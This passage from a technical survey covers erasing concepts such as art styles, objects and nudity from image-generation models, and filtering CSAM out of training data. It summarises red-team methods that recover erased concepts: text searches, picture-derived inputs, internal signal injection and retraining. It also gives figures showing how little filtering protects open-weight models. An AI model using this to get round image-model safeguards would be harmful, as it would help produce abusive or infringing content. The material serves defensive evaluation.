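These methods all weaken the response to a concept's name, but they may leave different amounts of the concept in the model. Lu and colleagues distinguish between guidance-based avoidance, which steers the model away from a concept, and destruction-based removal, which makes the model less able to produce it. After avoidance, the words "Van Gogh" no longer produce his style, but the weights still encode it. After destruction, the words may still guide the model toward his style, but the model is now so unlikely to produce it that it generates something similar instead.

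The study tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three art styles. One test tracked what the models drew in place of the concept as the erasure grew stronger. Two methods seemed to destroy the concept. Gradient ascent trains a model to become worse at the concept, and Task Vector finds the change to the weights that would strengthen the concept, then applies the opposite change. Models edited in these ways often converged on one consistent replacement. Both versions of ESD gave more varied pictures, closer to what a model draws without a prompt.

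This test can mislead, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, because avoidance can also produce a consistent replacement. UCE, for example, is designed to turn every erased painter into "art". They therefore combined the test with several attempts to bring the concept back. They classify UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u as avoidance because erased concepts returned far more often after these methods than after gradient ascent, though gradient ascent did more damage to unrelated pictures. The 2023 paper on ESD had claimed that users could not circumvent its erasure even with access to the weights.

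This result occurs because ESD's training applies its target only when the prompt names the concept, so the model learns a reaction to that prompt. The result looks surprising because ESD's derivation begins with a model in which every picture that resembles the concept is less likely, which would destroy the concept. ESD-u changes weights that also matter for other prompts, so its effect spreads further, but its target is the same.

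Some methods do not fit clearly into either group. Task Vector largely resisted searches for text inputs that bring the erased concept back, yet it filled in a masked part of *The Starry Night* recognisably. The visible part of the painting may have helped, so this is weaker evidence of retained knowledge than a Van Gogh produced from text alone. STEREO, which trains a model against such inputs, also resisted these searches but often completed pictures of the concept that the unedited model had begun.

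Lu and colleagues did not test TEA or HiRM, but both are avoidance methods by construction, because neither changes the denoising network or removes what it learned about Van Gogh. A developer using either method could claim that the model no longer responds to his name, and perhaps that no text prompt will produce his style, but not that the model has lost the ability to produce it. That may be enough for a company that keeps the model on its own servers and controls which encoder it uses, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that control.

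For all the methods, scores on prompts that name the concept are a poor guide to how much of it remains in the model. UCE scored better than ESD-u on those prompts, but the concepts it erased came back more easily.

### Cost and newer models

Erasing a concept takes little computation compared with leaving it out of the training data, which requires training the model again. According to the ESD paper, Stability AI used 150,000 hours of processor time to train Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered images. The figures below come from different papers and machines, so only large differences between them are informative.

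| Method | What it changes | Reported cost | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoising network | 1,000 training updates; 16.3 GB of memory | Stable Diffusion 1.4; adapted to Flux |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | Under a minute; 6.5 GB | Stable Diffusion; later 3.5, Flux and Infinity |
| TEA | Text encoder | 5 seconds of training | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5; transferred to Flux |
| HiRM | First block of the CLIP encoder | 1.6 GB | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5; transferred to Flux |

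The memory figures are from Lee and colleagues, who measured the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Researchers designed ESD and UCE for models with separate cross-attention layers. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux have no such layers. They process the text and the picture together, and encode the prompt with T5 as well as CLIP. Methods that change only the text encoder are easier to transfer to these models, though they don't always transfer completely. HiRM's edited CLIP encoder works in Flux without further training, but HiRM doesn't change T5, which may be why it removed only about half of the unwanted content in some tests. TEA trained all of Stable Diffusion 3.5's text encoders, and these also worked in Flux.

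*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) compares UCE with its own method, BLOCK, on ten styles. The models tested include two sizes of Infinity, a newer model that builds a picture in stages from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. BLOCK replaces the layer that passes text into the image network with a trained substitute that splits the text signal into many separate features. To erase a concept, it redirects the features that the concept activates so that they produce the output of an empty prompt.

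The paper counts an erasure as successful when a classifier does not recognise the style. But the classifier also often failed to recognise styles in pictures from the unedited models. The first column of figures is calculated from the accuracy the paper reports for those models.

| Model | Style not recognised before any edit | After UCE | After BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9% | 61.8% | 69.6% |
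| Flux | 68.2% | 67.4% | 88.6% |
| Infinity, smaller | 61.2% | 68.6% | 86.8% |
| Infinity, larger | 36.8% | 76.8% | 85.4% |

On Flux, UCE's apparent success rate of 67.4% is no better than leaving the model unedited, because Flux is poor at these styles. The scores for objects are easier to interpret, because the classifier recognised the objects in about 95% of unedited pictures. UCE erased objects better than BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5 (84.5% against 68.0%) but worse on the other three models.

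BLOCK also uses computing time at different stages from the other methods. A one-time preparation of Stable Diffusion 3.5 takes about 100 minutes. After that, erasing each concept takes less than a second, but every picture takes 0.6 seconds longer to generate. A service that produces a million pictures a day would need about 167 more hours of machine time each day. UCE, TEA and HiRM add no time per picture. The method of Shi and colleagues needs no training, but it runs the denoising network twice at every step.

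Kumar and colleagues argue that BLOCK suits open-weight models because its substitute layer is part of the model, whereas a user can remove an added module. This advantage holds only if the developer erases the concept before first releasing the model, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux are already public.

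## Whether erased concepts stay erased

Almost any erased model suppresses the concept when a prompt names it. To find out whether the concept stays erased, researchers have to try to bring it back. As Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasure or Erosion?*, a model that produced only black images would get a perfect score for erasure, so researchers also have to check what else the model has lost.

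### Seven methods under several tests

Lu and colleagues distinguished avoidance from destruction partly by trying to recover the ten objects and three art styles they had erased, using white-box access to the models. In two tests, they searched for text inputs that would bring the concept back. In two others, they had the edited model complete a picture that either had a part missing or had been started by the unedited model. In another test, they added randomness while the model was generating the picture.

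The table covers the ten objects and gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object. The last column gives the same figure for objects that the model should still be able to generate. RECE, a successor to UCE, repeats the edit to block remaining ways of generating the concept.

| Method | Prompt naming the object | First text search | Second text search | Unfinished picture | Added randomness | Objects to be kept |
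|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |

On prompts that name the object, all seven methods stay below 5% and look about equally good. The other tests separate them widely.

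An adversary needs only one approach that works, so the most important figure for each method is its highest:

$$R_{\max}(M) = \max_{\mathcal{P} \in \mathcal{T}} R_{\mathcal{P}}(M)$$

Here $R_{\mathcal{P}}(M)$ is the risk defined earlier, the share of inputs in a collection $\mathcal{P}$ for which model $M$ still produces the concept, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains every collection the testers tried. Adding a collection to $\mathcal{T}$ can raise this maximum but cannot lower it.

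Each of the four recovery tests produced the highest recovery rate in the table for at least one erasure method. The first text search did so for UCE, ESD-x and RECE, the second for gradient ascent, the unfinished picture for ESD-u and STEREO, and added randomness (narrowly) for Task Vector. The first text search was the strongest overall, but a tester who relied on it alone would have put STEREO's recovery rate at 6.3% and missed the 21.2% found with the unfinished picture. The results also varied for individual pictures, and in some cases added randomness brought back a church after both text searches had failed.

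The percentages for the test with added randomness count only the most convincing of 24 pictures for each prompt, so they don't measure the chance that any one picture shows the object. The table leaves out the test with a missing part. In that test, the classifier recognised the object in 62% to 69% of pictures for every method, against 78% for the unedited model, but it judged the whole picture, most of which the testers had supplied.

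The unfinished pictures came from the unedited model, and anyone who has that model does not need to recover anything from the edited one. The test is good evidence about what remains in the weights, but it does not represent a likely misuse.

### Recovery from pictures and internal signals

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested erased models with inputs derived from example pictures as well as ordinary prompts. The erasure methods included ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains the model against hostile prompts, and the concepts were ten everyday categories such as airplanes. With ordinary prompts, the object appeared in 96.1% of the unedited model's pictures, 26.5% of ESD's, 18.5% of UCE's and 15.0% of Receler's. Hostile prompts raised the rate to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE, but Receler's barely changed, at 14.8%.

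For methods without Receler's kind of training, the rate passed 90% in the worst case, where the testers had white-box access and used inputs derived from pictures, with no text. ESD and UCE mainly change how a model responds to words, so an input without words largely avoids the change.

Weng and colleagues also propose a remedy that finds the erased object in the unfinished picture and replaces that region with noise. It reduced recovery by up to 40% in the hardest setting. But it uses an unedited copy of the model to find the object, so it suits a company's own servers better than an open-weight release.

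A newer audit, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), measured how the unedited model responds internally to a concept, then added part of that response to the erased model as it generated images, without changing the prompts or weights. The audit covered six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and MACE, which combines changes to cross-attention with small trained add-ons.

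The audit covered four objects (a cat, a bicycle, a truck and a fire hydrant) and four painters. The erased object came back in more than half of the pictures for 20 of the 23 combinations of object and method. Georges Seurat's style came back in more than half of the pictures for all five methods tested on it. The styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner came back in no more than 15% of the pictures for any method. Each figure is the better result from two versions of the test, so the rates somewhat overstate how reliably the audit recovers concepts. Random signals of similar size usually recovered little or nothing.

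The researchers warn that the added signal may supply what the model has lost. They also found pictures with the textures or parts of a concept but not the whole. Seurat painted in small dots of colour, so a classifier might recognise his style in a picture just because the signal added dots. The result for his style is therefore weaker evidence that the concept survived erasure than a picture of a complete bicycle would be.

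In this audit, Van Gogh's style returned in 12% of pictures after ESD-x and in none after ESD-u, but these low rates do not mean the style was gone, either. *VisualErase* reports a test that starts from an existing picture and uses no text, in which the style returned in 60% of cases after ESD. The rate for the eight earlier methods in that comparison ranged from 46% to 74%, compared with 76% for the unedited model.

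The input to this test already contains the style, as it does when filling in part of *The Starry Night*, and someone who gets back a picture they already had gains very little. Recovery is more serious when it lets someone make new pictures of the concept, as a successful text search does.

### Retraining an erased model

Anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain it. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether brief retraining brings erased concepts back. They tried two forms of retraining on models from which ESD or UCE had erased ten objects and five art styles.

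A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9% of the unedited model's pictures and in 0.5% after erasure with ESD. Retraining raised the rate to 76.7% or 47.0%, depending on its form. Erasure with UCE lowered the rate to 11.2%, and retraining raised it to 48.8% or 58.3%. Results varied a lot between objects. After UCE, one form of retraining restored the French horn almost completely, while recognition of the tench, a freshwater fish, reached only 4.5%.

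Liu and Zhang conclude that the methods suppress concepts without removing them. Their results show clearly that the erasure doesn't last, but less clearly why, because retraining can teach a model something new as well as revive what it knew. After one form of retraining, pictures from the ESD models scored about three times as high for similarity to the five styles as the unedited model's pictures, so the retraining must have added something. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to give the same retraining to a model that had never learned the concept.

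An erased concept might also return when somebody adapts a model for an unrelated purpose. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) calls the ability to withstand later training "erasure persistence" and notes that it has received little attention in existing methods. Farashah and colleagues likewise list resistance to relearning as an open problem for TEA.

### Damage to what should remain

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Side Effect Evaluation, whose 5,056 prompts combine 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red metallic chair". The objects belong to eleven categories, such as vehicles and furniture. They tested six erasure methods, generating four pictures per prompt and evaluating them with four automatic judges, whose results largely agreed.

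The unedited model drew the requested object 92% of the time. After an erasure, it drew what should have remained 67% of the time with UCE and between 53% and 58% of the time with the other five methods. The damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. In one example, erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

Erasure also made the model more likely to give an attribute to the wrong object. When a prompt paired an erased object that had some attribute with an object that had not been erased, the second object often took on the attribute. For instance, after "bench" was erased, a request for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. Such errors appeared in 35% of the unedited model's pictures and in 52% to 61% of pictures after erasure.

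On the same benchmark, erasure also failed without an adversary. Erasing "bird" stopped models from generating plain birds but not a red bird. When the researchers erased a whole category, models could mostly still generate its members. In seven of the eleven categories, members still appeared in more than 80% of pictures, whichever erasure method was used. After UCE erased "vehicle", the rate was 94%, down from 96%. That might be acceptable to a developer who only wanted to remove the word "vehicle", but not to one who wanted the model to stop generating vehicles.

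Saha and colleagues found that erasing variants such as "red couch" and "large couch" one after another worked better than erasing them all at once. But long sequences of edits can damage other images. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) reports on models from which 100 art styles had been erased in turn. With an earlier method, SPEED, the damage built up as the edits accumulated, and SPEED did worst on styles. The paper's own method, CEASE, preserved the styles not targeted for erasure better than any other method tested.

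Komaei Koma and colleagues tested 16 methods of erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts further from the erased concept, asking for harmless scenes such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The results may not carry over exactly to erasing objects or styles. The table gives the change in the average score on one benchmark of such scenes, the share of two-object prompts drawn correctly on another, and the share of ordinary test prompts on which the erasure worked.

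| Method | Change in average score | Two objects drawn correctly | Erasure worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 35.1% | – |
| ACE | 0.0% | 34.3% | 99.5% |
| SPM | +0.4% | 32.3% | 59.0% |
| UCE | +1.2% | 26.8% | 93.5% |
| ESD | −10.5% | 24.0% | 93.0% |
| MACE | −16.6% | 24.2% | 89.5% |
| EraseDiff | −83.7% | 0.3% | 100.0% |

UCE's performance on prompts with two objects fell by nearly a quarter, a drop that isn't visible in its average. It still drew single objects as well as before, so a test using only single-object prompts would have missed the drop. Across all the methods, the ability to place objects correctly in relation to each other declined most.

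The paper describes a consistent trade-off between erasing well and preserving the rest. EraseDiff fits this pattern, but ACE erased more than MACE and caused much less damage. But these erasure scores come from ordinary prompts, so they do not measure how well ACE would resist a determined search.

The choice of benchmark can change which methods seem to preserve the most. UCE preserved more than any other method in the tests by Lu and colleagues and by Saha and colleagues. But it did badly on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of painting styles and objects, according to results cited by Lee and colleagues. After UCE had erased one object, a classifier recognised the other objects only 39% of the time, and after UCE had erased one style, it recognised the other styles only 60% of the time. UCE's results may depend partly on which concepts the developer listed to preserve.

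### The best results of 2026

Lee and colleagues tested HiRM, which changes only the first block of the text encoder, with two of the tests designed by Lu and colleagues. The erased concept was recognisable in 9.4% of pictures that the unedited model had begun and in 7.0% of pictures generated with added randomness. HiRM scored 81.1% on unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent and STEREO had allowed less recovery in the same tests (1% to 3%) but scored only about 52% on unrelated concepts.

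HiRM therefore seems slightly less resistant but much better at preserving other concepts. The comparison isn't exact, because Lee and colleagues took the rival scores from the earlier paper. Erasing one concept is unlikely to have improved the others, yet HiRM's 81.1% is higher than the roughly 78% that the earlier paper reports for the unedited model on the same objects.

The test conditions also favoured HiRM. In the unfinished-picture test, the erased model took over early, which makes recovery harder. STEREO's rate was 3.2% when the erased model took over early and 21.2% when it took over later. For objects and styles, HiRM was not tested against either of the two text searches, one of which had been the strongest test overall.

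*VisualErase* has the strongest result for erasing a style. After it erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4, none of seven recovery tests brought the style back. Six searched for prompts or other text inputs, and the seventh was the text-free test that had recovered the style after every earlier method.

VisualErase trains the model to turn noisy pictures in the style into realistic versions of the same scenes, both with the prompt and without it. The paper also tested the parts of this training separately. In the table, FID measures how much a model's pictures of everyday scenes differ statistically from real photographs, and a lower score is better.

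| Version | Style recovered without text | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76% | 14.0 |
| Trained with the prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| Trained without a prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Trained both ways | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus training to preserve other content | 0% | 14.7 |

Training with the prompt alone barely helped against the text-free test. Training without a prompt nearly solved that problem but made everyday pictures much worse. The extra training to preserve other content repaired most of that damage without bringing the style back.

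This is a real advance on earlier methods, but it was shown for only one style on one older model. Each test seems to have used about 50 cases, so even with zero recoveries, the true recovery rate could still be around 6%. None of the seven tests retrained the model. *VisualErase*'s first author also led the work on the text-free test, so the method's developers knew that test unusually well. FID was measured here on everyday scenes, so it doesn't show whether the model can still paint like Munch.

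Farashah and colleagues tested TEA's erasure of styles only with ordinary prompts. They measured how much erasure changed the pictures, with 0 meaning no change. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA and ESD both changed pictures meant to be in Van Gogh's style by 0.40, but TEA changed pictures in other artists' styles less, by 0.18 against 0.26. UCE changed the other artists' styles by only 0.05, but it also changed Van Gogh's by only 0.25. These scores measure how selective each edit is, but not whether anyone could get the style back.

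*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that its method reaches the "Pareto frontier" for art styles, meaning no method it was compared with erased better without preserving less.

### The same two errors

Recovering an erased concept is like evading a hash match, and damaging neighbouring concepts is like producing false matches. The strength of the edit is the equivalent of the matching threshold.

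| | Hash matching | Concept erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Something gets through | An altered copy of a listed photo no longer matches | An erased car reappears |
| Something harmless is hit | A teapot matches a bicycle | The model can no longer draw tractors |
| A stricter setting | A higher threshold catches more altered copies and more teapots | A stronger edit suppresses more cars and more tractors |

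Farashah and colleagues describe the same tension for erasure. A change strong enough to suppress a concept tends to affect harmless prompts too, while one that strictly preserves harmless prompts leaves ways for an adversary to recover the concept. Lu and colleagues' results fit this closely, since ranking their seven methods by how much they preserved gives almost the same order as ranking them by their highest recovery rate.

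However, this is only a tendency. A better hash function can reduce both errors at once, and a better erasure method seems able to do the same. In the benchmark by Saha and colleagues, RECE erased the most and preserved the second most of the six methods, while SPM did worst at both. The last step of VisualErase's training also reduced the damage with no measured loss of resistance.

Hash matching and concept erasure can both fail even when nobody is trying to evade them. Casual cropping can break a hash match, and someone who asks for a red bird may get one from a model with "bird" erased. But these tests have no clear counterpart to deliberate collisions, in which an outsider makes an innocent picture match a listed hash. The damage to images of tractors comes from the developer's own edit to the model.

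As the number of targets grows, hash matching also flags more harmless images, and erasure does more damage to harmless concepts. A new hash adds a small chance of a false match but doesn't affect the other entries on the list. Erasures can interact because each one changes weights that other concepts share, so a new erasure can worsen the damage from earlier ones or undo part of their effect.

False hash matches are easier to notice and correct than the side effects of erasure, because people can review and appeal them. If a developer has erased the concept of a blue couch from a model, someone who asks for a blue chair and gets a poor one has no way of knowing about the erasure.

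## Leaving the concept out of the training data

Erasure usually leaves part of the concept in the model's weights, and testers have often brought it back. In concept filtering, the developer removes images of the concept from the training data before training the generator on what is left. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers often call this kind of retraining the "gold standard" because an image left out of training cannot have affected the model's weights.

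Bogen and colleagues distrust the phrase because the guarantee covers the training data, not the pictures the model produces. Deleting an image from a collection doesn't delete everything that might help a model draw something similar. A model trained without a single copyrighted image of Spider-Man might still produce pictures that resemble him, since generators go beyond the examples they learned from.

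### Concepts that combine

A model trained on pictures of teapots and pictures of knitted scarves may be able to draw a knitted teapot. This ability makes generators useful, but it also means that removing illegal images from the training data is not enough. CSAM combines two concepts, children and sexual content, and Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that a model may combine them even if its training data contained no CSAM. A developer therefore has to leave out at least one of the two concepts altogether. Child safety organisations such as Thorn recommend keeping images of children out of datasets that include adult sexual content.

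Filtering therefore involves two searches. The first is for copies of known illegal images, which hash lists can find. The second is for all pictures of children, most of which are ordinary photographs. It requires a detector that recognises what a picture shows, which a perceptual hash cannot do.

### Cleaning LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a public list of 5.8 billion links to web images, with captions, and developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) reported checking it with PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes and classifiers, and finding 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely CSAM. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers viewed no abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection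 confirmed matches where possible.

LAION, the non-profit that publishes the dataset, withdrew it at once. It then compared the dataset with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, and 3,114 from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It released the cleaned version eight months after the withdrawal (LAION, 2024).

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on links to CSAM known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. But it used only cryptographic hashes, so a resized copy of a known image would not have matched. The big lists also seem to have missed a lot. They produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 links matched only Thiel's much shorter list, which came from an investigation of the same dataset. Thiel guessed in an interview (*Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix 2023) that the true number was two to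 five times what he had found. LAION's total is at the low end of that range.

Thiel also worried that a cleaned list would help people find the illegal pictures, since anyone could compare it with the old list and see which links had gone. LAION therefore removed about 65 million links, most of them to legal pictures that its filters had scored as suspect, so that the few illegal ones are hidden among the rest. Removing the links does not change the models that developers had already trained on the old list.

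Companies scan private training data in the same way, and Amazon's experience shows how much the right matching threshold depends on what happens after a match. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) reports that Amazon accounted for most of the more than one million AI-related reports that NCMEC received in 2025. Amazon said it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. That is sensible for choosing training data, where a false match removes only one picture out of billions. But Amazon also reported the matches to NCMEC, which said it could do nothing with the reports because they lacked details such as where the images came from.

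The reports also confused the public. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that for six months journalists and legislators thought 380,000 of them involved AI-generated images, although Amazon says none did.

### Security as a game

Creţu and colleagues judge whether filtering works by defining security as a game between a developer and an adversary, an approach borrowed from cryptography. The developer provides a model, and the adversary may change it, if their access allows, before submitting an input. The model then generates one picture, and the adversary wins if it shows what they wanted.

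Nobody can test every possible input, so the researchers measure how many tries a given adversary needs. If each try succeeds with probability $r$, all of $n$ independent tries fail with probability $(1-r)^n$. The difficulty is the smallest $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance of success the adversary wants, here 95%. The rates below are invented, and the last column assumes five seconds per try.

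| Success rate per try | Tries for a 95% chance | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 15 seconds |
| 0.25 | 11 | 55 seconds |
| 0.01 | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4 hours |

For small rates, the number of tries is close to $3/r$, so a defence that halves the success rate only doubles the number of tries. A defence that cuts the rate from 25% to 1% delays a patient adversary by less than half an hour, even though the reduction looks impressive in a table of results.

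Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer choose a period that an adversary should need, such as 20 years, and check whether

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time it takes to change the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and judge one picture, $Q_\alpha$ the number of tries from the first formula, and $t_{\max}$ the chosen period. At five seconds per try, one machine could make about 126 million tries in 20 years, so the success rate would have to be below one in 42 million. For open-weight models, the researchers want changing the model to take about as much effort as training one from scratch, which would make $t_1$ very long.

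Ordinary tests can't establish rates that low. Suppose a developer generates 900 test pictures and none shows the concept. The developer can then be 95% confident only that an adversary working in the same way would need at least 900 tries, or an hour and a quarter.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays the same from one try to the next. A rate of 0.25 could mean that every prompt works a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of prompts always work and the others never do. In the second case, anyone who has found a working prompt, or been given one, needs only one try from then on.

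### Detectors that find 94%

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated methods for finding images of children, using the picture, the caption or both. On a sample of about 10,000 captioned pictures of people, the best method found 93.9% of the images with children but also flagged 35% of the images without any. Some of the false alarms came from searching captions for fragments of words, which can flag "celebration" because it contains "brat".

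The researchers then applied this method to all 2.3 million pictures in the collection the sample came from. It removed 27% of them, although only about 7% showed a child. By these figures, roughly three-quarters of the deleted pictures showed no children, and the method left nearly 10,000 pictures of children in the collection. In a second collection, of 34 million pictures with faces, it missed more, leaving about 519,000 pictures of children. At either rate, a dataset of billions of pictures would still contain millions that show children.

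Screening is also slow. Checking two billion pictures one after another would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. Developers can run many checks in parallel, but they have to pay for the machines.

### What the filtered models still drew

Next, the researchers trained generators on filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections. Experiments with CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in, with the glasses replacing the second concept. People then judged whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

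With black-box access, testers needed at most 12 tries for a 95% chance of success on the filtered model from the smaller collection, and at most 9 on the one from the larger. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) puts the extra effort at up to about ten tries, which implies that the unfiltered model needed about two. If so, filtering cut the success rate per try from more than three in four to slightly less than one in four, a large drop that still adds little work for an adversary.

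Testers who had white-box access and changed the filtered models needed one more try than on the unfiltered model for the smaller collection, and no extra tries for the larger one. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives open-weight models "no protection". It offers limited help for closed-weight models, which companies keep on their own servers.

Filtering did change the pictures, so "no protection" slightly overstates the results. Raters judged the children drawn by filtered models to be at least six years older on average than those drawn by unfiltered ones, and a gap of about three years remained after testers changed the models. The average age of about 15 is also close enough to 18 that some of the successes may be matters of opinion. The researchers counted a success whenever a rater was at least slightly confident.

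Using glasses as a stand-in for CSAM leaves more doubt than the counting rule does. Creţu and colleagues chose glasses because they change how recognisable a face is, but they acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that a model's abilities may differ between the two. Nobody can legally check this. The study's models were also small by commercial standards, and the researchers expect the defence to be weaker with larger datasets, since the same detector would miss more images.

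### When the filter is perfect

Creţu and colleagues also looked for a concept with no pictures in the training data. They used a version of Stable Diffusion that was older than Sprigatito, a cartoon cat that the Pokémon games introduced in November 2022. No prompt they tried produced the character. After further training on pictures of it, the model drew Sprigatito wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. The name might have helped, because it contains the Spanish word for a small cat, but the model still succeeded in 85 attempts when the name was scrambled.

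Paintings gave a similar result. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator on nine million photographs, after filtering out paintings and drawings. The researchers checked 10,000 of the remaining pictures by hand and found no paintings, though about 70 showed other artwork such as sculptures and logos. They then gave the model up to 50 works by each of 17 painters. Participants compared its pictures with those Stable Diffusion made when prompted with the painter's name, and 76% of the time they said this model's picture better matched the painter's style.

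Prior training on art still helped. Participants chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time over a stronger imitation method that used Stable Diffusion. But Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect an artist's style.

Sprigatito was never in the older model, but the model could generate it after further training. An erased concept that returns after retraining may therefore not have survived the erasure.

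Filtering may work better for text than for images. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents it as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight language models. One possible reason is that a model can learn what a cartoon cat looks like from a few pictures but needs far more material to learn a body of technical knowledge.

### Missing playgrounds

Filtering also removes whatever else was in the deleted pictures. The filtered model trained on the collection of pictures with faces was worse at generating playgrounds. Nearly everyone photographed in a playground is a child or is standing next to one, so few such pictures were left. The model trained on the smaller collection did not have this problem, probably because more than half of its training pictures contained no people, and enough pictures of empty playgrounds remained.

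Requests for "mother" became slightly easier to satisfy, but the women looked older, and the babies that had often appeared with them were gone. On the collection of faces, requests for "mother" or "woman" also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures. A standard measure of overall image quality mostly showed no significant change, so a developer who relied on it would have missed these effects.

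Many of the deletions were mistakes, but a more selective detector helped on only one of the two collections. On the collection of faces, it stopped "mother" from looking older and "woman" from looking stylised, but on the smaller collection it made playgrounds harder to draw. Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make these related concepts easier to draw again. The bias would remain, because a filter always removes some kinds of playground or mother more often than others.

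Filtering children out of the training data also makes a model worse at generating playgrounds, because the two appear in the same photographs. Erasing a concept from a trained model does similar damage, but the cause is that related concepts share weights. Erasing "blue couch", for example, makes the model worse at generating blue chairs.

### Prospects for stronger filtering

Better detectors would help models that stay on a company's servers. A filter may not have to catch every example of a concept, because a model needs a certain number of examples before it can imitate something. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimates this number at 200 to 600 images for one artist's style or one person's face. The study compared artists and people who appear in the training data with different frequencies, since training a new model for each count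 would have cost too much.

They count about 213,000 images for Van Gogh. A detector that found 94% of them would miss nearly 13,000, more than twenty times the upper estimate. It would have to find about 99.7% to leave fewer than 600, and about 99.9% to leave fewer than 200. These figures do not apply directly to a concept as broad as "child", but they show that a detection rate that sounds high can still be far too low. Creţu and colleagues suggest identifying which images contribute to the unwanted ability, so that detectors can focus on those and ignore, for example, a child in the distant background.

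OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a CSAM image classifier in November. Such a classifier can supplement hash lists, but it is designed to detect illegal images, so it doesn't prevent a model from combining concepts it learned from legal ones.

A developer could instead filter out the other component, sexual content, and keep images of children and playgrounds. LAION offers a version of its cleaned dataset that does roughly this. It leaves out 3% of the original links, far less than the 27% that the child detector removed, though LAION aimed only to exclude most images with sexual content. Creţu and colleagues rejected this approach because "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define and therefore to detect. They also note that the makers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images that scored high for explicit content, but other researchers could still get the model to generate such content.

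The most drastic choice is to filter all images of people out of the training data. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers did this and then could not get it to draw a person. Few users would want a general image generator that cannot draw people.

Filtering could also be worthwhile just because it forces an adversary to make more attempts, as long as someone can observe them, which the developer of an open-weight model cannot. Suppose a company's monitoring notices 2% of attempts to misuse its model and can link them to one person. It has a 20% chance of noticing at least one attempt in 11, and a 99.8% chance in 299. A filter that forced the adversary to make 299 attempts would therefore make detection almost certain, even if it delayed them by only 25 minutes. The filter in the experiments added only about ten attempts, and Creţu and colleagues doubt that small barriers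 deter people who are already willing to break the law. They did not test filtering in combination with other defences, but they call for such tests.

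## Checks run on servers, on phones and in downloadable models

A company can notice repeated attempts to misuse its model only if they happen on its own machines. Hash matching faced the same limit in August 2021, when Apple proposed checking for CSAM partly on its customers' phones. This is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks content before the device encrypts or uploads it.

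### Apple's proposal

Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021. As New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* describes, the check would run partly on the phone and partly on Apple's servers:

1. The phone computes the NeuralHash of each photo on its way to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo library.
2. It compares the hash with an encrypted list of known CSAM stored on the phone. The encryption hides the result from the phone and its owner.
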